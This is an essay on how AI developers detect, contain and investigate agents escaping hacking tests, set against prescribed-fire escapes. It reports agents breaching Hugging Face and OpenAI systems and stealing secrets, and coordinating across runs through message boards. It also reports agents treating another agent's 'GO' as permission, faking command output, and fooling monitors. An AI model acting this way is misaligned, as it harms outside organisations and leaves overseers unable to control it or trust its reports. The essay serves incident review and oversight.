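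On 9 July agents broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. Early on 11 July they obtained secret data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their first command on one of them. In under 13 hours they went from a single process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By the end of 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

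The agents coordinated their work with their own stop signals, such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP". One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI notes that some agents declined to take part. When one agent refused, however, hundreds of others kept working. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken.

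All four triggers had been met by 13 July, but no staff member appears to have known. A trigger is useless if nobody is watching for it. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved those monitors using lessons from this incident, so they might do less well against a new kind of escape.

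Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the package service. By then agents were already attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at 14:43 they read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in its cloud. According to the event log in OpenAI's technical report, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, though the report's introduction dates the first containment measures to 20 July. The AI Security Institute took less than one hour to end all its runs that month.

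On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in, and had found the name of OpenAI's package service while investigating. The two companies had been investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now has a trigger for stopping. Its monitors read models' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They may also end it sooner.

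Under the new rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it and did not think they had one.

Under the rule, staff could have received a page at 12:03 on 19 July and paused the tests at 12:33, which would have stopped the agents more than two hours before they read the 956 secrets. It is less clear whether the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. The alert was accurate, so it was not a false positive in the ordinary sense, but staff who trace an alert to a hacking test may feel they have explained it and close it. OpenAI should state that an alert is false only if the activity did not happen or was within the test's scope.

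The rule has other gaps. The alerts in June and July came from network security tools, but OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule in connection with the monitors that read reasoning. The half hour also starts when staff receive the page, not when the agent acts. For concerning activity in general, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting it, so if a page took that long, an agent could keep acting for an hour after detection. And "expected to pause" is a weaker requirement than a "no" on the go/no-go checklist. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, which would handle an overnight alert better than any instruction to staff.

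OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Anyone who receives the page should be able to pause a test without asking permission, but only a named person should be able to restart it. Similarly, the Forest Service lets a line officer prohibit a burn that the officer is not qualified to authorise.

The first signs appeared in training runs in May. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes a check on continuing training runs as well as on starting them. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

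### False alarms and late stops

A rule to pause tests whenever staff are unsure will cause many unnecessary pauses. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how many alerts are real and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and failing to pause during a real escape costs an extra $5 million. With these invented figures, pausing is worthwhile if at least one alert in 250 is real, a threshold that depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Suppose also that a half-hour check costs $500 and correctly dismisses 95 percent of false alarms. Two real escapes happen in a year, and the evaluator receives 100 alerts, or 1,000 with a more sensitive monitor.

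| Policy | Yearly cost with 100 alerts | Yearly cost with 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Never pause | $10 million | $10 million |
| Pause at every alert | $2 million | $20 million |
| Check, then pause if in doubt | $0.2 million | $1.5 million |
| The same, but staff wrongly dismiss one real escape | $5.2 million | $6.5 million |

With 1,000 alerts, pausing every time leads to twice the loss of never pausing, so some kind of check is essential. With 100 alerts, checking first gives the lowest loss only if staff never dismiss a real escape. If they dismiss one of the two real escapes, pausing every time would have been better. On 27 June OpenAI's staff checked an alert and cleared it, although it was real. An evaluator with few alerts should therefore pause first and investigate afterwards, and one with many should require strong evidence before anyone dismisses an alert.

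OpenAI's experience suggests that the real ratio may be even higher than 250 to one. The pause in early July lasted about two days. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security work. On 26 August, more than five weeks after it connected the events, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI describes the cost and delay as significant but gives no figure, and Hugging Face had costs of its own. Some of OpenAI's measures were also a response to the abilities of its next model.

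The example leaves out how false alarms affect people. Staff who have paused 50 tests over false alarms will be quicker to dismiss the next alert, and managers with a release date will start to ask why the tests keep stopping. An evaluator can guard against this by recording every dismissed alert with the reason and having someone else review a sample each month. If any dismissed alert turns out to have been real, the half-hour check is too lenient.

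## Patrolling after a burn and searching after a test

When a crew stops lighting a prescribed burn, logs, stumps and roots are still burning. Mop-up and patrol deal with that heat, and can last for days or weeks after most of the crew has gone home. AI evaluators have a similar job after a test, because an agent may have entered a real system unnoticed or left behind something that another agent can use.

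### How crews deal with the remaining heat

Crews usually mop up from the control line inwards. They spray hot spots, break up burning logs, dig out stumps and feel the ash for warmth with a bare hand. They also search the ground outside the line for spot fires. Firefighters call the strip they have cooled "cold black".

Crews seldom put out the whole unit. The agency wants the fuel to burn, so crews often leave the middle to burn out by itself. Working there is also dangerous because fire weakens trees, which can then fall without warning.

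The plan for Colorado's Lower North Fork burn shows how planners can match patrols to the drought. According to the Colorado Department of Natural Resources' *Lower North Fork Prescribed Fire* (2012), it used the Keetch-Byram drought index and gave these guidelines for fallen needles and timber:

| Drought index | When to check the control line | What to put out |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 09:00 on the day after the burn | Hazardous concentrations of fuel |
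| 200 to 500 | 09:00 and 15:00, until there is no smoke within 100 feet of the line | Smoke within 50 feet, by the second day |
| Above 500 | 08:00 and 18:00 daily until there is no smoke within 200 feet, then once a day for four days | All smoke within 200 feet |

These guidelines were optional, but the plan also required someone to patrol for at least three days after the burn, and then to continue until substantial rain or snow fell or someone declared the fire out.

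A patroller who relies on sight can miss heat that gives off no visible smoke. Handheld or airborne infrared cameras can find some of it, but they measure heat at the surface, so they may miss a root burning deep in the soil or under thick snow.

### Lower North Fork, March 2012

On Thursday 22 March, the Colorado State Forest Service lit the 50-acre unit on land owned by Denver's water utility. Years earlier, machines had shredded much of the brush and small trees there, leaving a layer of woody debris and many stumps, which had since dried out. Fire can smoulder in the roots of such stumps for days or weeks.

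At first, the crew did more mop-up than the plan required. The plan called for about a dozen people and two engines on Friday, but 34 people and five engines came. They used more than 6,000 gallons of water and cooled a strip 200 feet wide around the whole unit. The guidelines called for much less because the drought index was below 300. The crew stayed out of the middle because they kept hearing trees fall.

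On Saturday one person patrolled and saw two smokes well inside the unit, one from a deep layer of decaying needles. The patroller took down the burn's signs along a highway, hoping that any driver who saw smoke would then call 911. After hearing the patroller's report, the burn boss and the district forester decided that nobody needed to patrol on Sunday. That afternoon the National Weather Service warned of possible dangerous fire weather on Monday.

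Sunday was the third day after the burn, so leaving the site empty broke the plan's three-day rule. Shortly after noon the weather service issued a red flag warning, its alert for weather in which fires can spread fast. The burn boss and the patroller got the warning by pager that evening, but staff decided the 200-foot strip was enough. In high winds, the plan required crews to stay until they had mopped up 200 feet "and/or the wind event has subsided". The "and/or" allowed a crew that had finished the strip to leave before the wind arrived.

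The patroller returned on Monday morning with two firefighters and a pickup truck, leaving the fire engine at the station. They saw the same two smokes. By about 12:30 they had packed up the hose, pump and water tank, partly to be ready to help with wildfires elsewhere. About ten minutes later, wind was blowing embers out of the middle of the unit and relighting charred material in the cold strip.

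The three firefighters caught two small spot fires outside the line. At 13:30 the patroller found another, about ten feet across, in a dip where fire had also crossed the line the previous October. Twenty minutes later it covered 1.5 acres, and at 14:30 the patroller declared an escape. The wildfire burned 4,140 acres and killed three residents at their homes, according to Wildfire Today's *Another report about Lower North Fork Fire offers recommendations*.

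Wildfire Today initially reported that Monday was the fourth day of mop-up and that the patrol had seen no smoke before the wind rose. The state's review corrected both points.

### Why 200 feet was not enough

The Colorado Department of Natural Resources reviewers noted that fire crews across the country use a 200-foot strip and that it works in most conditions, but concluded that it was too narrow for a high wind while fuel was still burning inside. The planners' own computer model had predicted that embers from a burning treetop could travel more than 300 feet in winds above 15 mph. On the day of the escape, gusts at ground level reached 55 mph.

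The model would not have predicted the many embers that moved along the ground, "like fleas" in one description. None of the witnesses had seen fire spread that way before.

The reviewers rated the effect of the missed Sunday patrol as neutral because they could only speculate about whether a patroller would have put out anything more. This seems fair, since someone patrolling on Sunday would probably have seen the same two smokes, judged them too far inside the line to matter and gone home. The larger fault was in the standard, which measured how far the crew had worked from the line instead of how much heat remained.

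Taking down the hose is harder to excuse, because the crew knew about the red flag warning and could see smoke. The reviewers thought the hose would have done little to help three people in that wind. It might still have helped in the first minutes, when the patroller had to drive down to a creek for water.

The reviewers recommended basing mop-up on the fuel and heat left in the unit and on the forecast. Near homes, they wanted patrols to continue until little or no heat remained. People who had worked on the burn suggested using infrared devices to find hot spots.

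### Calf Canyon, January to April 2022

Nearly ten years later, staff on the Santa Fe National Forest were still planning to check burned piles by eye. The forest's *District Wide Pile Burn Plan* (2021) covered the piles in Gallinas Canyon, rated the work as low complexity and required a crew of at least three. The prescription required only continuous snow over the whole unit and weather that would disperse the smoke. The holding plan included the sentence "Because of required snow, holding will not be an issue."

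Someone had to patrol until the burn was out, as often as the burn boss decided. The burn boss also had to watch the weather after ignition to check that the snow would last. The plan's technical reviewer had suggested adding that the snow should persist while the piles smouldered, so staff had thought about an early thaw. But snow can also cover the smoke that a patroller would look for.

Crews lit the piles over several days in January under "varying amounts of snow cover", according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center. This seems to conflict with the plan, which required continuous snow, although the snow may have varied only in depth. On 26 January the Santa Fe National Forest announced that crews had finished 266 of 374 acres with "full consumption" of the piles, according to NM Fire Info's *SFNF Continues Gallinas WUI Prescribed Pile Burn* (2022). Full consumption met the plan's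 goal of burning about 90 percent of the wood, but it did not show that the ground underneath was cold.

The burn ended on 29 January. Seventy days later, on 9 April, someone reported smoke near the site, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Largest fire in New Mexico history caused by planned burns*. Crews built a line around a 1.5-acre fire and spent the next couple of days checking that there was no heat or flame near its edge. On 19 April the fire flared up again and crossed the line. Strong wind on 22 April spread it much further, and it merged with the Hermits Peak Fire.

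The crews therefore had a second chance, and they again relied on checking the edge, as the Colorado crew had. An area of 1.5 acres is small enough to search thoroughly for heat, and the district had good reason to do so, because the Las Dispensas burn had escaped in the same dry, windy spring, three days before anyone reported the smoke. But the district was also fighting that fire, which probably left few people for a small one that seemed to be under control.

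*Wildfire Wednesdays #141* quotes Forest Service leaders as writing that such a long underground burn had been "nearly unheard of until recently". But it happened twice that winter. A pile burn from February 2022 also survived under wet snow and became the Cerro Pelado Fire, according to the Rio Rancho Observer's *Forest Service to blame for Cerro Pelado Fire near Jemez Springs*. The Gallinas district also had an earlier warning that snow was unreliable. During its 2017–18 pile burns, snow melted quickly and fire spread from the piles, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas RX Review 2018*. That fire stayed within the project area, which may have made the warning easier to discount.

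By July 2023 firefighters were checking piles with handheld thermal devices and drones, as Claims Journal (2023) reported. The Santa Fe forest has since gone further, ordering a flight with an infrared camera that can detect a heat source the size of a dinner plate before it declared its burns from autumn 2025 and winter 2026 out. The flight found no heat, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *All Prescribed Fire Projects Declared Out; No Heat Detected*. Staff still patrol the units, which is sensible because a camera can miss heat.

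### Anthropic's first search

A fire usually produces smoke that a stranger can report, but the owner of a computer system may not notice an intrusion. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had detected nothing, so the evaluator had to find the intrusions itself.

Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July 2026 because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except one it could not yet reach.

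Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a hacking test. To get through them quickly, it used what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look instead of checking every record in the same way. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access.

Staff came across those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. They scanned the runs and found the fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

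Anthropic doesn't explain in detail how the search missed these runs, but the problem seems to have been its choice of which records to examine. That choice depended on knowing which tests could reach the internet, and Anthropic had already been wrong about this when it told its models that they had no connection. A patroller who checks only where the crew expects heat can miss a fire for the same reason.

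### A search in two stages

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. It included everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. Having an AI model read all of them closely would have taken a great deal of time and computing power, so Anthropic searched in two stages:

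1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts for harmful actions.

The initial scan has to be broad because Claude reviews only the transcripts that the scan flags. Many false alarms are acceptable, since Claude will dismiss most of them. If the scan flags 98 percent of real incidents and Claude recognises 90 percent of those, the whole search will find about 88 percent.

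The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a weak test of the search. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The result doesn't show how many less serious incidents there were.

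An evaluator could test such a search better by planting 100 invented escapes among the real transcripts. If the invented escapes were varied enough and the search found 95 of them, the evaluator could usefully estimate how many real ones it misses.

An AI reviewer can also repeat another model's mistake if it trusts that model's explanation. Anthropic tested some newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, on its three main incidents. They missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's argument that nothing around it was real. The two-stage search did find that incident.

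Network logs avoid this problem because they record a connection regardless of what the model believed about it. An evaluator can use them to find which machines contacted an outside address, then read the transcripts from those machines. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

AISI had an easier task because the evaluation had only 122 runs. Its staff reviewed all of them, using automated scanning and expert reading. AISI is also auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

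### What a run leaves behind

A password that an agent has stolen still works after the run ends, until someone changes it. Files and accounts also remain until someone removes them, and agents in later runs can use all of these.

In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts and files, which later agents did. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left and to notify the users it had dealt with.

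The message board on OpenAI's package service had the same effect. Agents left notes, tools and credentials there, and agents in separate runs used some of the credentials to get further into Hugging Face's systems.

These leftovers also distort the results. An evaluator usually wants to know what a model can do from a fresh start. If an agent solves a task with a password that an earlier agent stole, its score will overstate what it can do alone. So evaluators have a scientific reason to clean up between runs, even when nothing has reached anyone outside the test.

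Repairing the servers may not be enough. In early July OpenAI took the compromised service offline and removed the shared credential from new runs, but within days agents had built a new message board by a different method. OpenAI thinks training had reinforced the habit. If so, the habit was stored in the model, where server repairs could not remove it. An evaluator who finds that agents have misused a training environment should be suspicious of any model trained in it.

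### When a test is out

An evaluator should not treat a test as safely over just because every run has finished. That would be like treating "full consumption" of the piles as proof that the ground was cold. A lack of alerts is also not enough evidence if the evaluator monitored only the places where it expected trouble.

Before calling a test out, an evaluator should be able to show that:

- every run, and every process that an agent started, has stopped;
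- logs kept outside the sandbox account for every outside connection;
- someone has listed the accounts, credentials, files and messages that agents created or obtained, and has removed or disabled them or told their owners.

The owners of the affected systems have to do part of this work. An evaluator can delete its own copy of a stolen password, but only the company that issued the password can replace it. While Anthropic could not reach one of the three companies in its first report, that incident was not fully contained, however well Anthropic had cleaned its own machines. Anthropic had notified all the affected parties by the time it published its September assessment.

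Evaluators should also decide in advance what will make them search again. A red flag warning should bring a crew back to a burn that seemed secure. Similarly, another developer's disclosure of a new kind of escape should send evaluators back to their old transcripts, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic. They can do this only if they have kept the transcripts. An evaluator that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost its record of the January incident before August.

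The person in charge of a test should stay responsible until it is completely over, as a burn boss does until the fire is out, but a separate reviewer should confirm that it is over. In Colorado, the people who all agreed that the unit was secure had also been responsible for burning it. The infrared flight over the Santa Fe forest provided evidence that did not depend on the crew's confidence. The reviewer should not have helped run the test and should have logs that the testing team cannot alter. If a contractor built the test environment, the reviewer also needs the contractor's records, because the developer's records may not show how the network was set up.

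After a serious escape, an outside organisation should check as well. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. Such broad access is worth insisting on because Anthropic first dated its earliest incident to April, which was wrong by about three months. Its staff found the error while gathering the transcripts for METR to examine.

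## Investigating an escape

NWCG requires a formal review whenever a burn boss declares a wildfire or a regulator issues a notice of violation over smoke. It also encourages agencies to review burns that went well.

### What a fire review must cover

Every required review needs a chronology, the burn's objectives and prescription, an account of the social and political setting as well as the weather, and lessons from the people who were there. After a declared wildfire, NWCG also wants reviewers to analyse five subjects:

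1. how severe the season was, and what the weather and the site were like before the declaration;
2. whether the plan was consistent with agency policy;
3. whether the crew's actions were consistent with the plan;
4. the qualifications, experience and involvement of the administrator who approved the plan;
5. the qualifications and experience of the other key people.

The burn boss should prepare a file for the reviewers with unit logs, individual statements, weather readings and photographs.

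The "appropriate" agency administrator starts the review. NWCG recommends a team of independent peers and strongly recommends including other agencies, but it requires neither. A federal agency must send the final report to its own national fuels lead. The lead "should" then pass a copy to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center, which keeps a public library of reviews. Under this standard, an agency could have its own staff do the review and never publish it.

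NWCG also describes smaller reviews for crews to hold even when no fire has escaped. After each shift, the crew should compare what they planned with what happened. Before a burn, they can hold a "before action review", in which they assume that the burn has failed and suggest reasons why. NWCG wants the lowest-ranked person on the crew to take part. An evaluator could do the same in an hour by asking the team to assume that an agent has reached the internet and suggest how it got there.

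### Learning and blame

In a learning review, the team tries to understand why each decision made sense to the person who made it. In an administrative inquiry, an employer wants to know whether someone broke a rule or neglected a duty, and may discipline them. In a criminal inquiry, investigators look for evidence of an offence, and the people they question can refuse to answer.

The argument for a learning review is that the crew know things nobody else does. The weather log from Las Dispensas shows that the lookout took readings hourly when the plan called for one every half hour, but only the lookout can explain why. People are more likely to explain their decisions if they can't lose their jobs over the answer, and the explanation helps the next crew more than assigning blame would.

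But someone who knowingly ignored a danger should not be able to present it as just a lesson for others. People whose homes burned can also fairly expect to know whether anybody was at fault. In 2022, New Mexico's governor objected that nobody seemed to have been held to account. An employer can also order its staff to answer questions, which a learning team generally cannot do.

The two kinds of inquiry interfere with each other if they use the same interviews. NWCG recommends keeping the five analyses clearly separate from gathering lessons, since reviewers can usually do the analyses from documents. The Santa Fe National Forest did this after its 2017–18 pile burns in the Gallinas watershed. The forest supervisor asked for a Facilitated Learning Analysis, a type of learning review, on 12 February 2018, and the team finished it on 2 March. The forest covered the five required subjects in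 a separate document.

This seems like the right arrangement for most escapes, because investigators can use documents to show that somebody broke a rule without exposing what anyone said in confidence. It doesn't settle what to do when the only evidence of recklessness is something a person told the learning team. An agency should decide how to handle that case before the first interview and tell the people it interviews what it decided.

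### When an agency reviews itself

Some reviews, but not all, support the common suspicion that an agency reviewing itself will find that its staff followed the plan. In 2018, US Forest Service reviewers found that the Gallinas plan was current and consistent with policy, that the crew's actions were consistent with the plan, and that everyone was qualified. The agency's reviewers reached much the same conclusion about Las Dispensas four years later, as the National Park Service's board of inquiry had about Cerro Grande. But the Colorado reviewers recorded that nobody had carried out a patrol that the Lower North Fork plan required.

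The 2018 reviewers did not discuss two apparent problems with the dates in their review. According to the review, the district ranger signed the plan on 14 January 2015 and the technical reviewer checked it eight months later, on 18 September. Under the current standard, the technical review has to come first. The only ignition authorisation the review mentions ran from 1 November to 1 December 2017, but the district had started burning in early October, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center. A misprint might explain the first problem, and an earlier authorisation the second. But the reviewers described all the signatures as "valid and complete", and someone from outside the agency might have been more likely to ask about the dates.

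The questions reviewers have to answer probably matter more than their loyalty. Reviewers must compare the plan with policy and the crew's actions with the plan, but none of the five subjects requires them to ask whether the policy was good enough or whether the plan described the forest correctly. A fully independent team that stuck to those subjects might have cleared the Gallinas plan too.

When investigators find that everyone followed the rules and the fire still escaped, they should also treat the escape as evidence against the rules. The Cerro Grande board did so when it called the Park Service's policies seriously inadequate. The 2018 reviewers didn't draw a similar conclusion about burning piles on snow, though they had the evidence to do so.

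### What the Gallinas district already knew

Besides their findings of compliance, the reviewers recorded the real problem, which was that district staff relied on winter storms to stop fire from creeping away from the piles. Staff saw no need for control lines with snow on the ground, and they had been right in winters with normal snowfall. They expected the same in 2017, although a La Niña pattern was developing that would make the winter warm and dry.

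An earlier pile burn in the same watershed, Calf Creek, had been a warning. It became hard to control once the snow melted, and small spot fires started on adjacent private land. The reviewers also noted that the district had rotated burn bosses to give them days off, which left crews from elsewhere unsure who was in charge each day.

The reviewers made no recommendations. In 2021 the district's plan for burning piles still relied on snow to contain the fire, and piles lit under that plan started the Calf Canyon Fire in April 2022. By then the district had seen snow fail to contain fire twice in the same watershed and had a written review of both failures.

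### Do reviews change practice?

Reviews have had more influence on the national rules. The sources NWCG lists for the 2008 and 2013 versions of its standard include reviews of individual escapes from 1999 to 2009, including Cerro Grande. The current rules on contingency resources address much of the confusion that delayed help there.

The list also includes studies that compare many escapes. Deirdre Dether compiled lessons from escape reviews and near misses in 2005, and the Lessons Learned Center published a similar collection in 2008. In 2012, Anne Black and colleagues studied how agencies could use escape reviews to improve organisational learning. Comparing escapes can reveal a pattern that can't be seen in any single review, such as how often burns escape during mop-up.

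However, these comparisons leave out the burns that went well. Suppose crews chose an unrepresentative spot for the test fire in 60 of 100 escapes. If they did the same in 60 of every 100 successful burns, that choice would not help explain why burns escape. NWCG encourages reviews of successful burns, which could provide the missing data, but agencies have less reason to spend time on a burn that nobody complained about.

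In the foreword to its *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022), the US Forest Service promised to learn from escapes and to be "upfront with the public". In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, as Hill's office is now called, examined the reforms that followed. It concluded that the Forest Service had begun the reforms but was not fully following recognised practices for managing agency reforms.

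The interagency standard has changed more slowly, and in April 2026 NWCG still listed the May 2022 edition. Lessons can therefore take years to get into the rules, and in the meantime the people planning the next burn in the same canyon may not act on them.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the Hugging Face incident and negotiated the terms with them. METR had just set out what such an investigation should involve. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains, METR wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents or at least review them in depth. It published the proposal on 28 July 2026 and reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day. The access it got was narrower:

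| What METR proposed | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, and further data on request |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching training data for the cause | Out of scope |
| Judging whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
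| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits |

OpenAI said it had also locked its own researchers out of the internal model. That may have been sensible after the attack, but it meant nobody outside the company could test how the model behaved in similar situations.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee investigated the escape. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits, of which it used about $400,000. The original plan was a single two-day visit, for which OpenAI staff had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way is good for reconstructing an intrusion but tends to leave out what else the agents were doing. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some the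 investigators already had. METR substantially revised its report as a result.

Many transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that their judgment was much worse than that of human researchers. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had also faked the output of some of their own commands. The fakes METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out more convincing ones.

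OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. For example, it limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. But METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms of its work, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report points out.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and it acknowledged that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction. It stands by its findings, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back is only partly independent.

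### The decisions nobody outside examined

METR's seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they worked together and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question. None of the questions covered decisions by OpenAI's staff, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was explicitly out of scope.

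A fire review on those terms would describe how the fire behaved without comparing the plan with policy or examining the role of the administrator who signed it. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that an internal team noticed in May and the later attack on the company's own systems.

As a result, OpenAI is the main source for the public account of why staff let a run continue on 27 June and how the tests restarted on 7 July. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to check it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was impressed by METR's findings but complained that OpenAI's report showed little self-reflection about decision making and safety culture. METR could not cover that subject because the agreement excluded it.

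A narrow investigation was a reasonable way to start. METR argues that a quick first investigation can establish basic facts while a fuller one takes weeks or months, and it published an account of the agents' behaviour just over five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. But the people who made the decisions will remember less each month, so OpenAI should commission the fuller investigation soon.

### The dismissals

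In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It announced on 9 October that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

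The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say that Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and that OpenAI was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along. By their account, Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, had been discussing commitments on monitoring AI with other companies. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's account that the IT department had failed to remove. Only Korbak's dismissal therefore has a reported link to METR.

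Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI has not identified the information or the policy, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their conduct. A company can have good reasons to fire someone who mishandles secrets, even a safety researcher.

Future investigations could suffer regardless of who is right. An outside investigator needs employees who can explain which records exist and what they mean. If those employees believe that a misjudged message could end their career, they will share as little as they can. Korbak and colleagues fear that this has already begun, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also protect OpenAI, because it could point to the rule someone had broken. An evaluator should write such rules before it needs them, and include a promise not to punish anyone for honest answers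 that stay within them.

### Outside reviews since September

Anthropic offered METR broader terms for the four incidents in Irregular's tests. Under the agreement Anthropic announced on 9 September, its employees may share confidential information, and the company intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary. Eight weeks from that date was early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. AISI also planned an outside review of its own incident.

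METR has published two other pieces of work on Anthropic, but neither investigates the escapes. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based entirely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that rival developers couldn't benefit from it. METR was free to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence.

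More than 100 people have asked for stronger terms by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They argue that developers should let independent evaluators work inside the company and examine any significant incident of real-world harm. They also say that the evaluators should keep full editorial control and that no payment should depend on what they find. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not meet the condition on editorial control, because OpenAI could redact the report.

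Four days after the letter, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that somebody could exploit, but less sense for a finding about who approved a test, which an attacker couldn't use.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. The dismissed researchers had worried that OpenAI might use their firing to end its work with METR, which has not happened. They had also worried about narrower access, and seem to have been at least partly right about that.

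OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

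These assessors have a different job from investigating an escape. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo may explain publicly what limits it worked under, but the approved list would seriously hamper an incident investigation. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring before July would have had good reason to want the company absent when they first spoke to an investigator.

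### A library of escapes

Each entry in the Lessons Learned Center's library gives a place, a date, a type of incident, a short account and some keywords. According to the entry for the 2018 Gallinas review, the district declared a wildfire because ash might have entered the city's water supply. A planner in another state can read the entry without requesting anything from the Santa Fe National Forest.

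The closest equivalent for AI may be METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. METR also wants developers to log such incidents systematically. For now, most detailed accounts are on the websites of the companies involved, and each company chooses its own format and what to include.

Some of those accounts contain better evidence than a fire review can. Anthropic published the transcript of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, so other researchers can check the company's interpretation step by step. It is also setting up a process for regular reports on its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when. Publication can also have quick results. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its old transcripts.

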